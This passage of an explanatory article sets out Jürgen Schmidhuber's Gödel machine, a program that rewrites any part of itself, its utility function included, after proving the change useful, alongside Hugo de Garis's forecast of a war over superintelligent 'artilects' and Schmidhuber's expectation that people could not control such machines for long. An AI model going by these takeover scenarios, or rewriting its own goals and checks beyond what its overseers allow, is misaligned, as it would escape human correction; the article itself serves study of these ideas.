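# Jürgen Schmidhuber on self-improving machines and Hugo de Garis on the artilect war

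## Two researchers and the ideas they started from

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a machine improves its own design, including the part that makes the improvements. Two researchers working largely in Europe took this prospect seriously early on. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, asked how a program could rewrite itself without making itself worse, and he answered with a mathematical design. Hugo de Garis, an Australian who studied physics and later built artificial neural networks, predicted that people would go to war once they saw machines overtaking them.

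### The two men

Schmidhuber, born in Munich in 1963, studied at the Technical University of Munich. His 1987 diploma thesis, *Evolutionary Principles in Self-Referential Learning*, has "learning how to learn" in its subtitle. One program can improve how another learns, and for years he puzzled over what would then improve the first. Since 1995 he has directed IDSIA, an AI laboratory near Lugano in Switzerland. He is best known for long short-term memory, a neural network that can carry information across long sequences, which he developed in the 1990s with his student Sepp Hochreiter. In the 2010s it became the dominant technique for many language tasks.

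Schmidhuber returned to self-improvement in September 2003 with *Gödel Machines*, which describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite raises its expected utility (Schmidhuber, 2003). He claimed that a rewrite made under this rule is the best one available, given the machine's resources and starting assumptions, and that the rule also covers the code that makes the improvements. The work is pure theory, consisting of theorems about a machine that nobody had built.

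De Garis had a less orderly career. In a 2001 draft of *The Artilect War*, the book he published in 2005, de Garis (2001) tells how he left Australia after the army conscripted him for the Vietnam War, tutored mathematics students in Cambridge, and worked with computers in industry in Brussels until he grew bored and returned to university at 40. He took a doctorate in AI at the Université Libre de Bruxelles and moved to Japan early in 1992. In 1993 he joined a laboratory in Kyoto and announced that he would build an artificial brain of a billion artificial neurons by 2001. Colleagues laughed at him, since most people in the field worked with tens or hundreds. By 2001 he put the figure at nearly 100 million, a tenth of what he had promised but far more than the 16 neurons per network in his doctoral work.

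De Garis was giving warnings before he began building artificial brains. In the summer of 1989, he predicted in *What If AI Succeeds?* (de Garis, 1989) that computers would have as many artificial neurons as the human brain has neurons within one human generation, and that people would know how to use them in brainlike ways within two. The main question in world politics would then be who or what should be the dominant species. He asked for a world conference on the matter. In a companion paper written in May 1989, *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990), he put the moral side of the question to philosophers. "Artilect", from "artificial intellect", is his word for a machine vastly more intelligent than humans.

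By 2001 de Garis had divided the people in his scenario into three political camps. Cosmists want to build artilects, Terrans oppose building them, and Cyborgs want to become artilects themselves by adding machinery to their own brains. He expected Terrans and Cosmists to fight a major war in the second half of the 21st century that would kill billions, which he called "gigadeath". He wrote that he was a Cosmist at heart, but he warned the public because he thought humanity should have the chance to stop people like him.

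Both men began this work in Europe, but the label "European" describes little of what de Garis did afterward. He wrote the two 1989 papers in Brussels, did most of his brain-building in Japan, and put a Utah address on the draft of his book. He signed *The Artilect War*, a 2008 conference paper with the same title as the book, from Xiamen, China. The label fits Schmidhuber better, since he worked in Munich and Lugano until he took on a second post in Saudi Arabia in 2021.

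Felix Gers, a young German, worked with both men. In 1996 he worked for de Garis in Kyoto, where he invented the simplified neural model that made it possible to put the artificial brain into hardware. He then left for a doctorate in Switzerland, and in 2000 he, Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins published what became the standard form of long short-term memory.

| Year | Schmidhuber | De Garis |
|---|---|---|
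| 1947 | | Born in Sydney |
| 1963 | Born in Munich | |
| 1987 | Diploma thesis on self-referential learning, Munich | |
| 1989 | | Starts evolving neural networks in Brussels; *AI Magazine* article (June) |
| 1990 | | Paper in *Revue Internationale de Philosophie* |
| 1991 | Doctorate, Munich | |
| 1992 | | Doctorate, Université Libre de Bruxelles; moves to Japan |
| 1995 | Becomes a director of IDSIA | |
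| 1997 | Main paper on long short-term memory, with Hochreiter | |
| 1999–2000 | | Leaves Japan at the end of 1999; joins Starlab, a research laboratory in Brussels |
| 2001 | | Starlab goes bankrupt; moves to Utah State University; second draft of *The Artilect War* |
| 2003 | First version of *Gödel Machines* (September) | |
| 2005 | | *The Artilect War* appears as a book |
| 2006 | Fifth version of *Gödel Machines* (December) | Moves to China |
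| 2010 | | Retires |
| 2021 | Takes a post at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, Saudi Arabia | |

### Good's argument

Both men start from an idea of the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself, since people designed it. Those machines could design still better ones, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided, Good added, that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

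The first step of this argument is hard to fault, because it follows from the definition. The explosion is less certain, because each machine may improve on the last by a smaller amount. If every generation adds half as much as the one before it, the total gain never exceeds twice the first. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but many people have since doubted it, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, notes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

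Good had been more careful three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). He thought the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Getting from there to a baby, and from a baby to the baby Newton, would be mostly a matter of money. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, although he would have bet against it.

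Two asides in the 1962 essay come close to the later positions of Schmidhuber and de Garis. Good remarked that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and that the remedy was to let it improve itself instead. Schmidhuber's design likewise has one machine that persists through its own revisions. Good also worried that several such machines might come into conflict, so he wanted a single one under the control of the United Nations. In de Garis's scenario, the conflict comes earlier in the machines' development, and people fight one another over whether the machines should exist.

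Schmidhuber openly acknowledges his debt to Good's argument. In the Serious Science lecture *Gödel Machine*, he says that his machines in a certain sense formalize Good's informal remarks. De Garis used "ultraintelligent machine" as a synonym for "artilect" in 1989, but his 2001 draft relies much more on hardware. He reasoned that if chips went on shrinking at their usual rate, a single atom would store one bit by about 2020, and an object the size of an apple would then hold a trillion trillion bits. Storage is not intelligence, and colleagues accused him of confusing the two. He replied that science would sooner or later learn how nature builds a brain and copy it. People could then build an artilect without a machine that designs its successor, and such machines would mainly speed up the last stage.

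### Utility, axioms and proof

Schmidhuber needed a definition of "better" to turn Good's remarks into mathematics. He used a utility function, which is a formula that scores how well a machine's future goes. In his main example, the machine receives a number as a reward at each step of its life, and utility is the total reward it can expect from now until the end. The expected total is an average over possible futures, weighted by their probability. An even chance of 10 points or nothing is therefore worth 5, which is better than a certain 4. A designer could choose a different formula, for example one that scores the worst case or the reward per unit of time.

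An axiom is a statement that a formal system takes as given. The Gödel machine's axioms describe its hardware, environment, initial program and utility function in a notation exact enough for a computer to handle. In one of Schmidhuber's example axioms, the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1. A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule, such as inferring "B" from "A" and "if A then B". A machine can check a proof because checking it takes no insight.

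A proof covers every case that the axioms describe, while a test covers only the cases somebody tried. But if the axioms misdescribe the world, the machine can prove that a change is useful even when it isn't.

Proof also has a limit, which the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel found in 1931. He showed how to code statements and proofs as numbers, so that a statement about numbers can also be a statement about proofs. He used this to construct a sentence that amounts to "this sentence has no proof in this system". If the system proves only true statements, it cannot prove this sentence, because a proof would make the sentence false. The sentence therefore has no proof, which makes it true. Any such system leaves some truths unproved if it includes ordinary arithmetic and a computer can list its axioms. Adding the unproved sentence as an axiom does not remove the limit, because the enlarged system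 has an unprovable sentence of its own.

Schmidhuber took both a technique and a limit from Gödel. The technique is a form of coding that lets a program reason about its own text. The limit means that Schmidhuber's machine must pass over any improvement whose usefulness it cannot prove, even with unlimited computing power. He did not think this should worry anyone, since where no proof exists "humans cannot do much either". That seems too dismissive, because people often adopt unproved improvements by trying them and keeping what works, as evolution did.

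### Evolution in a computer

De Garis's method was the genetic algorithm, a program that improves candidate solutions by random variation and selection. He explains it with the experiment that started his career, in which he evolved a neural network that made a pair of stick legs walk across a screen.

The network had 16 artificial neurons, each connected to itself and the other 15, which makes 256 connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly a signal passes. With 8 bits for each weight, a string of 2,048 zeros and ones specifies the whole network. In his account, the computer starts with 100 random strings, builds the network each describes, uses it to drive the legs, and measures how far they walk in a given time. It keeps and copies the strings that produced longer walks. Occasionally it flips a bit in a copy, or cuts two strings at the same place and swaps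 the pieces. Most of these changes make the walking worse, and the program drops those strings. A few make it slightly better. After hundreds of rounds, the legs walk quite well.

No one proves anything or works out what the 256 weights should be. The experimenter chooses only the score, in this case distance walked, which plays much the same part as Schmidhuber's utility function. Whoever runs a Gödel machine has a proof that each change was worth making, provided the axioms are right, while de Garis had a network that walked but no such proof. He went on to evolve separate networks for a simulated four-legged creature he called Lizzy. Some produced movements, some detected signals and some selected actions. He planned to build an artificial brain by assembling a great many of these networks.

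### Where they part

The two methods lead to different expectations about whether a self-modifying machine can keep its goals. Schmidhuber holds that his can, because it accepts a change only if that change, together with all the later changes that would follow from it, is better by its present utility function. A rewrite that would damage the goal is therefore rejected before it happens. De Garis had no comparable guarantee for machines that grow by selection, and he did not believe anyone would find one.

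De Garis thought nobody could know what machines far superior to humans would do with them. The artilects might respect the species that made them, or they might care about it as little as a person cares about a mosquito. The Gödel machine does not settle the question, because its designers may write any utility function they can formalize, including one that leaves people out. Schmidhuber's expectations of such machines therefore have to come from his other arguments.

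Finally, de Garis thought it almost certain that people would fight a war over whether to build artilects. He wrote that he had lain awake looking for a realistic way to avoid it and had not found one. By contrast, Schmidhuber's design concerns a machine and its environment, and does not account for people who might want to stop anyone from building it.

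## Schmidhuber's Gödel machine: a program that rewrites itself only after a proof

A Gödel machine starts with two programs that share one computer. One is a problem solver, which reads inputs from the environment and sends back outputs. It can use any existing method, such as a standard learning algorithm for a robot. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for a proof that some change to the machine's software is worth making. Each program gets a fixed share of the computing time, so the machine can act, perhaps badly, while it looks for a way to act better.

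A rewrite can change both programs, the rule that divides the time between them, the axioms and the utility function. The only exceptions are a few cells that the hardware controls, such as the clock and the latest input. Schmidhuber attributed part of the machine's advantage over earlier self-improving programs, including his own, to this freedom. In the 1990s he and his colleagues built learners that changed their own learning rules and from time to time undid the changes that had not led to faster reward. Those learners could judge a change only after trying it, whereas a Gödel machine must prove that a change is useful before making it.

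### What the machine takes as given

The machine's life consists of numbered cycles, and it ends at cycle T. Write s for the contents of the machine's memory and Env for the state of the environment. Schmidhuber's standard utility function is then

u(s, Env) = Eμ[ r(time) + r(time + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here r(t) is the reward at cycle t, and "time" is the current cycle. Eμ[ … | s, Env ] is the expected value, given the present state and a probability distribution μ over possible futures. The sum runs from now to T, the end of the machine's life, so it already reflects any reward the machine might miss while it searches for proofs or copies code, and the formula needs no separate penalty for time spent thinking. T can depend on what the machine does. One of Schmidhuber's examples is a robot that burns at least a liter of gasoline an hour and receives reward in proportion to its lifetime.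 The robot has a reason to look for fuel even though its utility function has no term for fuel.

The proofs start from six kinds of axiom, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose a machine has 1,000,000 cycles left and can earn at most one unit of reward per cycle, by pressing a lever. Its present program presses the lever in half of the cycles and runs a proof searcher in the other half. Any rewrite takes 1,000 cycles, during which the machine earns nothing. The searcher is evaluating a rewrite that would delete the searcher and give all the time to the lever.

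| Kind of axiom | What it covers | In the lever example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How the memory changes from one cycle to the next | Any rewrite takes 1,000 cycles, and the machine stops after 1,000,000 |
| Reward | What inputs are worth, and what actions and computations cost | The input that follows a press is worth one unit, and no cycle brings more |
| Environment | How the world may respond to the machine's outputs | Every press brings that input, and nothing extends the machine's life |
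| Uncertainty | Arithmetic, probability theory and the handling of bit strings | Arithmetic is enough, because nothing is random |
| Initial state | What the memory held at cycle 1 | The program presses in half of its cycles and searches in the rest |
| Utility | The formula to maximize | Total reward from now to the last cycle |

The environment axioms are unusually strong here because they fix every response in advance. A designer who knows less can write weaker axioms, such as one stating only that the inputs come from some unspecified computable probability distribution.

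A program can produce a full copy of itself without containing one, so the initial-state axioms can describe the whole program even though they are part of it. If the program instead stored its full text, that text would have to include the axioms, which would include the text, and so on without end. An English instruction can reproduce itself in the same way: Print the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Anyone who obeys it writes out the whole instruction, including the quotation. The instruction needs only two copies of the phrase, one as an order and one as material to copy.

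Schmidhuber's argument rests on the fact that programmers can write programs that print themselves. If software can include a routine that prints the software, it can also include a routine that generates axioms about its own initial text, such as an axiom that bits 7 to 9 held 010 at cycle 1. The program stores this routine and uses it to produce axioms when a proof needs them. Schmidhuber did not insist on a complete description, because many theorems about the machine's behavior do not depend on every initial bit.

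### From a proof to a rewrite

The searcher tests short programs called proof techniques, which write the proofs. A proof technique may read any part of the memory, including the code of the searcher that is running it. At first it can write only to a reserved workspace and to three special variables. *Proof* holds the list of theorems so far. *Switchprog* holds a candidate program that would carry out a rewrite. *Switchbit* is 0 until the machine decides to run that candidate. Besides ordinary arithmetic, a proof technique can use six special instructions:

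- *get-axiom(n)* adds the nth axiom to the proof.
- *apply-rule(k, m, n)* applies the kth inference rule to theorems m and n and adds the result. If the rule does not fit, the technique stops.
- *delete-theorem(m)* removes a theorem to free memory, after which later steps cannot use it.
- *set-switchprog(m, n)* copies a stretch of the workspace into *switchprog*, which makes it the candidate rewrite.
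- *state2theorem(m, n)* reads bits m to n of the memory and adds a theorem about what they held at a particular cycle.
- *check()* tests whether the last theorem shows that the candidate is worth running now, and if so starts the switch.

A proof technique has no other way to change the proof, so it cannot add an invalid step, and the machine does not have to recheck finished proofs.

The instruction *state2theorem* is unusual because it turns an observation into a theorem without deriving it from anything. Schmidhuber included it so that proofs could draw on what the machine has learned from its inputs, and because running a program is sometimes the quickest way to find out what it does. But some parts of the memory change while the machine reads them. The pointer to the current instruction, for example, moves many times during the reading. *state2theorem* therefore first tests whether the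 bits will stay the same long enough, and does nothing if they won't. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a call at cycle 7,770,000 produces a theorem about four bits at cycle 7,775,555, because testing the bits and reading the clock take 5,555 cycles.

Observations can also contradict the axioms. Suppose the axioms imply that a certain input will be 0, and the machine records a 1. Its formal system is then inconsistent, and in standard logic anything can be proved in an inconsistent system, including that a disastrous rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber pointed out that probabilistic axioms often avoid this, since an event with a probability of 99.9 percent can fail to occur without contradicting them. A designer would be wise to keep certainties about the outside world out of the axioms.

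*Check()* looks for one particular form of statement, the target theorem:

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)]

The sign ⊕ means "the same memory, except that *switchbit* has this value". The left side is the utility of switching to the candidate at cycle t₁. The right side is the utility of not switching, in which case the old program keeps running and searching. The cycle t₁ must be slightly in the future because checking and switching take time. The machine can run a candidate only through *check()*. Once *check()* finds the theorem at the end of the proof, it confirms that t₁ has not passed, sets *switchbit* to 1, waits until t₁ has passed, and hands control to *switchprog*.

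A proof technique only has to work out which utility is larger, not the value of either. Schmidhuber's example is a change that doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines. If the change takes a tiny part of the machine's remaining life, it may be easy to prove it worthwhile without knowing how much reward the machine will collect.

Many kinds of rewrite can qualify. The machine might shift time from searching to acting, or start running experiments on its environment because the knowledge will be useful later. It might add proved theorems to its axioms as shortcuts. If it has 100 years to run and a hard problem to solve, it might prove that it should spend the first 10 building a faster computer. It can even replace its utility function, provided the new one is better by the old one's standard.

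### The Global Optimality Theorem

A program that accepts every improvement can get stuck, because a small improvement might rule out a much larger one that the program could have found by searching a little longer. The target theorem seems to allow this mistake, since it mentions only one candidate. Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem is meant to show that the machine avoids it.

The theorem assumes that the utility function can be formalized and that the axiom system is consistent. Under these assumptions, if the machine runs a candidate program because it has proved the target theorem, running that program now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find another one later.

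The proof takes a few lines. The machine can set *switchbit* to 1 and run the candidate, or leave it at 0 and keep searching, in which case it may find and run other candidates. The utility of leaving *switchbit* at 0 therefore includes every later rewrite the search would lead to and the time needed to find each one. If one of them were worth waiting for, the right side of the target theorem would be at least as large as the left, and the machine could not have proved that the left side was larger.

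In the lever example, if the machine switches now, it loses 1,000 cycles to the rewrite and earns one unit in each of the others, for a total of 999,000. If it never switches, it earns 500,000. If it waits for w cycles and then makes the best possible rewrite, it earns w/2 while it waits and at most one unit in each of the remaining 999,000 − w cycles. The total is at most 999,000 − w/2, so each cycle of waiting loses half a unit, whatever the search finds. The machine can prove this in a few steps of arithmetic, and it then deletes its own searcher.

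This argument depends on the axiom that no cycle brings more than one unit. Without it, a later program might earn two units per cycle. If the search would find that program after 100,000 cycles, waiting would bring 50,000 units during the search and 1,798,000 afterward, nearly twice as much as switching now. A machine that cannot rule this out, or show that it is unlikely enough, cannot prove that it should delete its searcher. A rewrite that keeps the searcher is often easier to justify, because the new program can still find whatever the old one would have found. Schmidhuber expected that most machines would speed up parts of the searcher or change the order in which it tries things, and would seldom abandon the search for proofs.

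Schmidhuber (2009) also concluded from the same proof, in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, that one proof covers every level of improvement at once, because a rewrite has to be useful together with the later rewrites it leads to. This was his answer to a question from his student days about what would improve the program that improves the learner. However, to carry out such a proof in general, the machine has to reason about what its successors will prove. That runs into the Löbian obstacle, which is that a consistent formal system cannot in general prove that whatever it proves is true.

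"Globally optimal" is also a weaker claim than it sounds, because the theorem compares the candidate only with what this particular searcher would go on to find. A far better program does not count if the searcher would need longer than the machine's lifetime to reach it. Consistency is also too weak a condition, since an axiom that the lever will always work can be consistent with the other axioms and still be false if the lever breaks tomorrow.

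Above all, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever prove that a rewrite is useful. If it never does, it runs its first program until the end. Schmidhuber's claim that a Gödel machine will never get worse than its initial problem-solving strategy holds only if the search counts as part of that strategy. A lever machine that never finds a proof earns 500,000 units, while the same problem solver without the proof searcher would have earned 1,000,000.

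### How the machine searches for a proof

Schmidhuber proposed that the searcher go through programs that write proofs, rather than through all possible proofs in order of length. The number of candidate proofs doubles with every extra bit, so long proofs are hard to reach that way. A proof that repeats the same kind of step ten thousand times is very long, but a program with a loop can write it in a few instructions. He called his method Bias-Optimal Proof Search, or BIOPS. It is only a suggestion for the initial searcher, and the Global Optimality Theorem does not depend on it.

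BIOPS assigns each proof technique a probability before the search begins, with higher probabilities for shorter techniques. Suppose the language has 8 instructions, all equally likely at every position. A technique with five instructions then has a probability of 1 in 8⁵ (32,768), or 2⁻¹⁵. In phase i of the search, BIOPS runs every technique whose probability is at least 2⁻ⁱ. The maximum number of steps for each technique is 2ⁱ times its probability. After running a technique, BIOPS undoes its changes to the workspace and tries the next one.

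Our five-instruction technique gets its first step in phase 15, and its allowance doubles with each phase, reaching 1,024 steps in phase 25. If it needs 1,000 steps to write its proof, it finishes in that phase. BIOPS uses a code in which no complete technique is the beginning of another, so the techniques' probabilities add up to at most 1. All techniques together therefore take at most 2ⁱ steps in phase i, and at most about 67 million in phases 1 to 25, not counting the time for undoing. A computer that performs a billion steps per second would finish in less than a tenth of a second.

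Each extra instruction makes a technique eight times less probable and delays it by three phases, which multiplies the total number of steps by eight. The search would take up to 2.2 trillion steps, or about 37 minutes on the same computer, to finish running a ten-instruction technique that also needs 1,000 steps. With twenty instructions, it could take 75,000 years.

Schmidhuber proved a second theorem about this search. Suppose some proof technique w can always prove a target theorem of difficulty k in at most f(k) steps. BIOPS then needs at most a constant times f(k) steps, even though w is not built into it. The constant is about 1 divided by the probability of w, because w receives a share of the running time equal to its probability. Computer scientists call such a search asymptotically optimal, since the constant stays the same as the problems get harder. In our example the constant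 is 32,768, and rounding up to whole phases roughly doubles it.

BIOPS can also learn from its successes, as long as rewrites leave it intact. It keeps the technique that proved the last target theorem, then spends half its time on new techniques that begin with the old one and half on techniques that start from scratch. If the old technique is useless for the next proof, the search slows down by only a limited factor.

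### Levin's and Hutter's searches

BIOPS adapts an idea that Leonid Levin published in 1973. Levin's universal search finds answers that are easy to check, such as two factors of a large number, which can be checked by multiplying them. Hutter (2002) explains in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* that the search runs all programs side by side and gives a program of l bits a 2⁻ˡ share of the time. If a 20-bit program can find the answer, the search takes at most about a million times as long as that program would take to find and check it.

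Levin's search does not work directly for a machine designed to maximize its reward over its lifetime. To measure by trial how much reward a program brings, the machine would have to run it for its whole lifetime, so it could test only one. Schmidhuber had the machine search for proofs instead, because it can check a proof about its whole future in a short time.

Marcus Hutter had already put proofs to work in this way. He was a researcher at IDSIA, and a Swiss grant of Schmidhuber's paid for his work. His algorithm, which Schmidhuber calls HSEARCH, starts from an exact specification of a problem and divides its time among three tasks. It spends 10 percent on listing proofs, and collects every program for which it finds a proof that the program solves the problem within some time bound. Another 10 percent goes into working out those time bounds for the input at hand. The remaining 80 percent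 goes into running the program with the lowest bound so far. If program p provably solves the problem within time tₚ(x) for input x, then HSEARCH takes at most

5 · tₚ(x) + d · (time needed to compute tₚ(x)) + c

The constants c and d depend on the program but not on the input. Suppose somebody could prove that a much faster method for multiplying large matrices works. HSEARCH would then be at most about five times slower than that method on large enough matrices, even if nobody ever told it about the method. (Schmidhuber gives the factor as barely above 1, but Hutter's 2002 paper proves 5 and says that he could get it down only to just over 4.)

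The problem is c, the time HSEARCH needs to find the proof, which doubles with every bit of the proof's length. Schmidhuber (2005), in *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners*, put the constants in Hutter's methods at typically above 10¹⁰⁰⁰. By Hutter's formula, c reaches that size once the proof is about 3,300 bits long, or roughly 400 characters of text. The usual notation for the speed of algorithms leaves out constants, so a method can count as optimal and still be useless. Hutter also warned about this and called his own bounds "tremendous".

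Hutter also designed AIXI, a model of an agent that acts optimally in a very wide range of unknown environments but needs unlimited computing power. In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, Hutter (2000) reduced it to a version that a computer could run in principle, which Schmidhuber calls AIXI(t,l). Before acting, AIXI(t,l) examines all proofs up to a certain length. It keeps every program of at most l bits for which it finds a proof that the program never overestimates its own expected reward. In each cycle, it runs each of these programs for up to t steps and takes the action proposed by the one with the highest estimate. There can be 2ˡ such programs, so even if l is only 100, it may have to run up to about 10³⁰ programs per action. Hutter wrote that removing this factor without losing the method's generality would probably be very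 difficult.

Schmidhuber's main complaint about HSEARCH and AIXI(t,l) was that their proof searchers are fixed, so a slow searcher stays slow. A Gödel machine can replace its searcher as soon as it proves that a faster one is worthwhile. It also proves fewer unnecessary results, whereas HSEARCH looks for programs that are correct for every possible input, even when only one input matters. To show that a Gödel machine could avoid the delays caused by Hutter's constants, Schmidhuber imagined one that starts with AIXI(t,l) as its problem solver, in a world where the best action is to press a lever repeatedly. With suitable axioms, a short proof shows that the machine should break off AIXI(t,l)'s long preparations and start pressing the lever.

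This advantage begins only after the first useful proof, and BIOPS has a large constant of its own. The machine finds a faster searcher almost at once if the shortest technique that leads to one has five instructions. It will never find a technique of fifty instructions, so if none shorter exists, the slowness Schmidhuber hoped to remove remains. He acknowledged that the initial search is optimal only in the weak sense that ignores constants. A Gödel machine has the better fallback, since its problem solver acts from the first cycle, while AIXI(t,l) is still searching through proofs.

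### Undecidability, uncertainty and the difficulty of proof

One of the three objections Schmidhuber expected rests on Rice's theorem, from the theory of computation. The theorem shows that no program can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless every computable function has the property or none does. A critic might infer that a machine can prove only trivial improvements. Schmidhuber replied that Rice's theorem concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a Gödel machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited life. He added that scientists prove many nontrivial theorems about particular algorithms.

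He is right that the objection fails, because Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, and a Gödel machine needs only one proof about one rewrite. But his appeal to the machine's limited lifetime does not help much in practice. The machine could in principle settle any question about its future by checking every case, though its lifetime would end long before it finished.

Manuel Blum's speed-up theorem also poses a problem. It shows that some problems have no fastest program, because for every program that solves them there is another that is much faster on all but finitely many inputs. Hutter avoided this difficulty by considering only programs that come with a proof of correctness. Schmidhuber cited Blum's result in conceding that some environments and utility functions make it impossible for the machine ever to prove a target theorem, in which case it never rewrites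 itself. This does not undermine the Global Optimality Theorem, which compares a rewrite with further searching, not with a fastest program.

Another objection is that exact proofs are unsuited to an uncertain world. Schmidhuber answered that mathematicians prove exact theorems about chance all the time, so a designer only has to add the axioms of probability theory. One of his examples is a theorem that, under certain conditions, a particular input will arrive within 15,597 cycles with a probability above 99.8 percent. The same method covers hardware errors. Even if nature is not computable, he argued, physicists describe it in finite strings of symbols, and a machine can reason with the same strings.

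This answers the objection logically, but the designer still has to supply the probabilities. In the 2009 version, the designer may specify a whole set of distributions when the true one is unknown, and Schmidhuber's example theorem then has to hold for every distribution in the set. A cautious designer will choose a large set, which makes it less likely that the true distribution is missing. But the larger the set, the fewer rewrites the machine can prove useful, because each proof has to cover more distributions. The designer has to trade safety against progress, and the theory doesn't specify how large the set should be.

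The hardest objection to answer is that proving theorems is difficult. Schmidhuber pointed out that the difficulty depends on the task and the axioms, and he gave examples in which the proof should be short. In one, it is 8:00 p.m., the machine's refrigerator is empty and the shops close at 8:30. The machine does not have time to plan the best route, but it should be able to prove that it has to leave now. He also noted that people had doubted whether universal program search could be practical until he and others got some versions to work.

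These examples are easy because their axioms already contain most of the answer. The lever machine's axioms state that nothing yields more reward than the lever. The hungry machine needs axioms about shops, streets and its own walking speed, detailed enough for a formal proof that a shopping trip will fill the refrigerator. Someone has to write all of these axioms correctly. For a harder case, such as a better learning algorithm for a robot in an unfamiliar building, even computer scientists usually have no proof that the new algorithm is better.

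The main limit on a Gödel machine is therefore likely to be the length of proofs. Gödel showed that some truths have no proof, but a machine with a finite life will run out of time on many improvements that do have one. Schmidhuber wrote that the machine "cannot profit from self-improvements whose usefulness it cannot prove in time". He still thought people should build Gödel machines, and he suggested adding useful theorems about the searcher to the initial axioms to help them start. People would then have to do the hardest part of the proving themselves.

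## Schmidhuber's view of what superior machines would do with humans

Schmidhuber expects machines to overtake people around the middle of this century and then to spread into space. He doesn't think people could control them for long. He is optimistic because he expects the machines to want mostly new things to learn, resources far from Earth, and dealings with other machines. None of this follows from the design of the Gödel machine.

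### Dating the transition

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), Schmidhuber extrapolated from the history of computing to a series of breakthroughs that ends in 2040. He calls this point Omega, a term he took from the French Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. Wilhelm Schickard built the first mechanical calculator in 1623. About two centuries later Charles Babbage designed a program-controlled computer, and about a century after that came Gödel's theorems and Konrad Zuse's working machine. The World Wide Web followed after another half century, in 1990. If each interval is half as long as the last, the next breakthrough falls in 2015 and all later ones fall within the following 25 years, because 12.5 + 6.25 + 3.125 and so on add up to 25.

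He found the same halving in 40,000 years of human history, counting back from 2040 in lifetimes of 80 years. He allowed each date an error of about 10 percent. These are some of his milestones:

| Lifetimes before 2040 | Date this gives | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 38,900 BC | Modern humans start to spread from Africa |
| 128 | 8200 BC | Agriculture and permanent settlements |
| 64 | 3100 BC | Writing |
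| 16 | AD 760 | Printing in China |
| 4 | 1720 | Enlightenment and first steam engines |
| 1 | 1960 | Commercial computers and spacecraft |
| ½ | 2000 | Personal computers and the Web |

Schmidhuber gave good reasons to distrust this list. He was born in 1963 and wanted to live to see Omega, so he might have picked the events that fit. A historian in 1525 could have done the same with European printing (1444), Columbus's voyage 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that, and concluded that history would converge in 1540. Schmidhuber also suspected that people give equal space in memory to ever longer stretches of the past. For example, the period from four to eight lifetimes ago might get about as much space as the period from two to four. If so, history seems to speed up toward the present no matter when someone writes the list.

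He kept using the pattern anyway. In Philip Oltermann's *Jürgen Schmidhuber on the robot future* (2017), a *Guardian* profile, each interval is about a quarter of the one before, and the intervals converge around 2050. If the same method can produce either ratio and either date, it is weak evidence for both.

His hardware estimates are easier to check. In 2017 he said that his company's neural networks had about a billion connections, against 100,000 billion in the human cortex. Computers were getting ten times faster every five years, so closing that gap would take five tenfold gains, or 25 years. He has also pushed back a related forecast. In 2006 he assumed a thousandfold speedup per decade and expected single machines to approach the computing power of all human brains combined between 2030 and 2040. Around the end of 2021, in an interview with the Swiss broadcaster SRF titled *Die Menschheit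 ist bloss Steigbügelhalter für etwas Grösseres* ("Humanity is merely a stirrup-holder for something greater"), he assumed a hundredfold gain per decade and put affordable computing power on that scale 50 years away. He still expected machines to surpass people within a few decades in almost everything that matters to people, a forecast that depends on software as well as speed.

### Curiosity as a motive

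Schmidhuber's theory of artificial curiosity describes a machine with two parts. A model predicts what the machine will observe, and a controller chooses what to do next. The controller earns a reward whenever the model improves. One way to measure the improvement is to count the bits the model needs to encode everything the machine has observed so far, including the bits that describe the model itself:

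curiosity reward = bits needed before learning − bits needed after learning

Suppose a machine films a swinging pendulum and needs 1,000 bits to store the film. Once the model has learned how pendulums move, the film takes only 600 bits, so the controller gets a reward of 400 for the bits saved. Watching the pendulum again brings no reward because the model has nothing left to learn from it, and static on a screen brings none because it has no pattern. The controller gets the most reward by looking for things that the model can't yet predict but could learn to. Schmidhuber thinks the same principle explains art and science in people, and his group has built simple artificial "scientists" that approximate it.

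Such a machine sets its own tasks, so nobody would have to order it to explore the solar system. The theory also helps explain an apparent contradiction in what Schmidhuber has said about people. A December 2017 interview in The Hindu was headlined *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us*, but elsewhere he predicts that machines will largely ignore us. Both could be true at different times, because people are complicated and a curious machine would have a reason to study them until it stopped learning anything new.

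A curious machine could still harm people, because an experimenter often learns more by interfering than by watching. In the same interview, Schmidhuber compares teaching values to an AI with raising children, who explore the world and whom adults punish for burning ants with a lens. Such a child may well be acting out of curiosity, and adults can stop the child because they are stronger. People would not have that advantage over machines that had outgrown them. The comparison supports teaching machines values early, but it doesn't show that the values will last.

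### Resources in space

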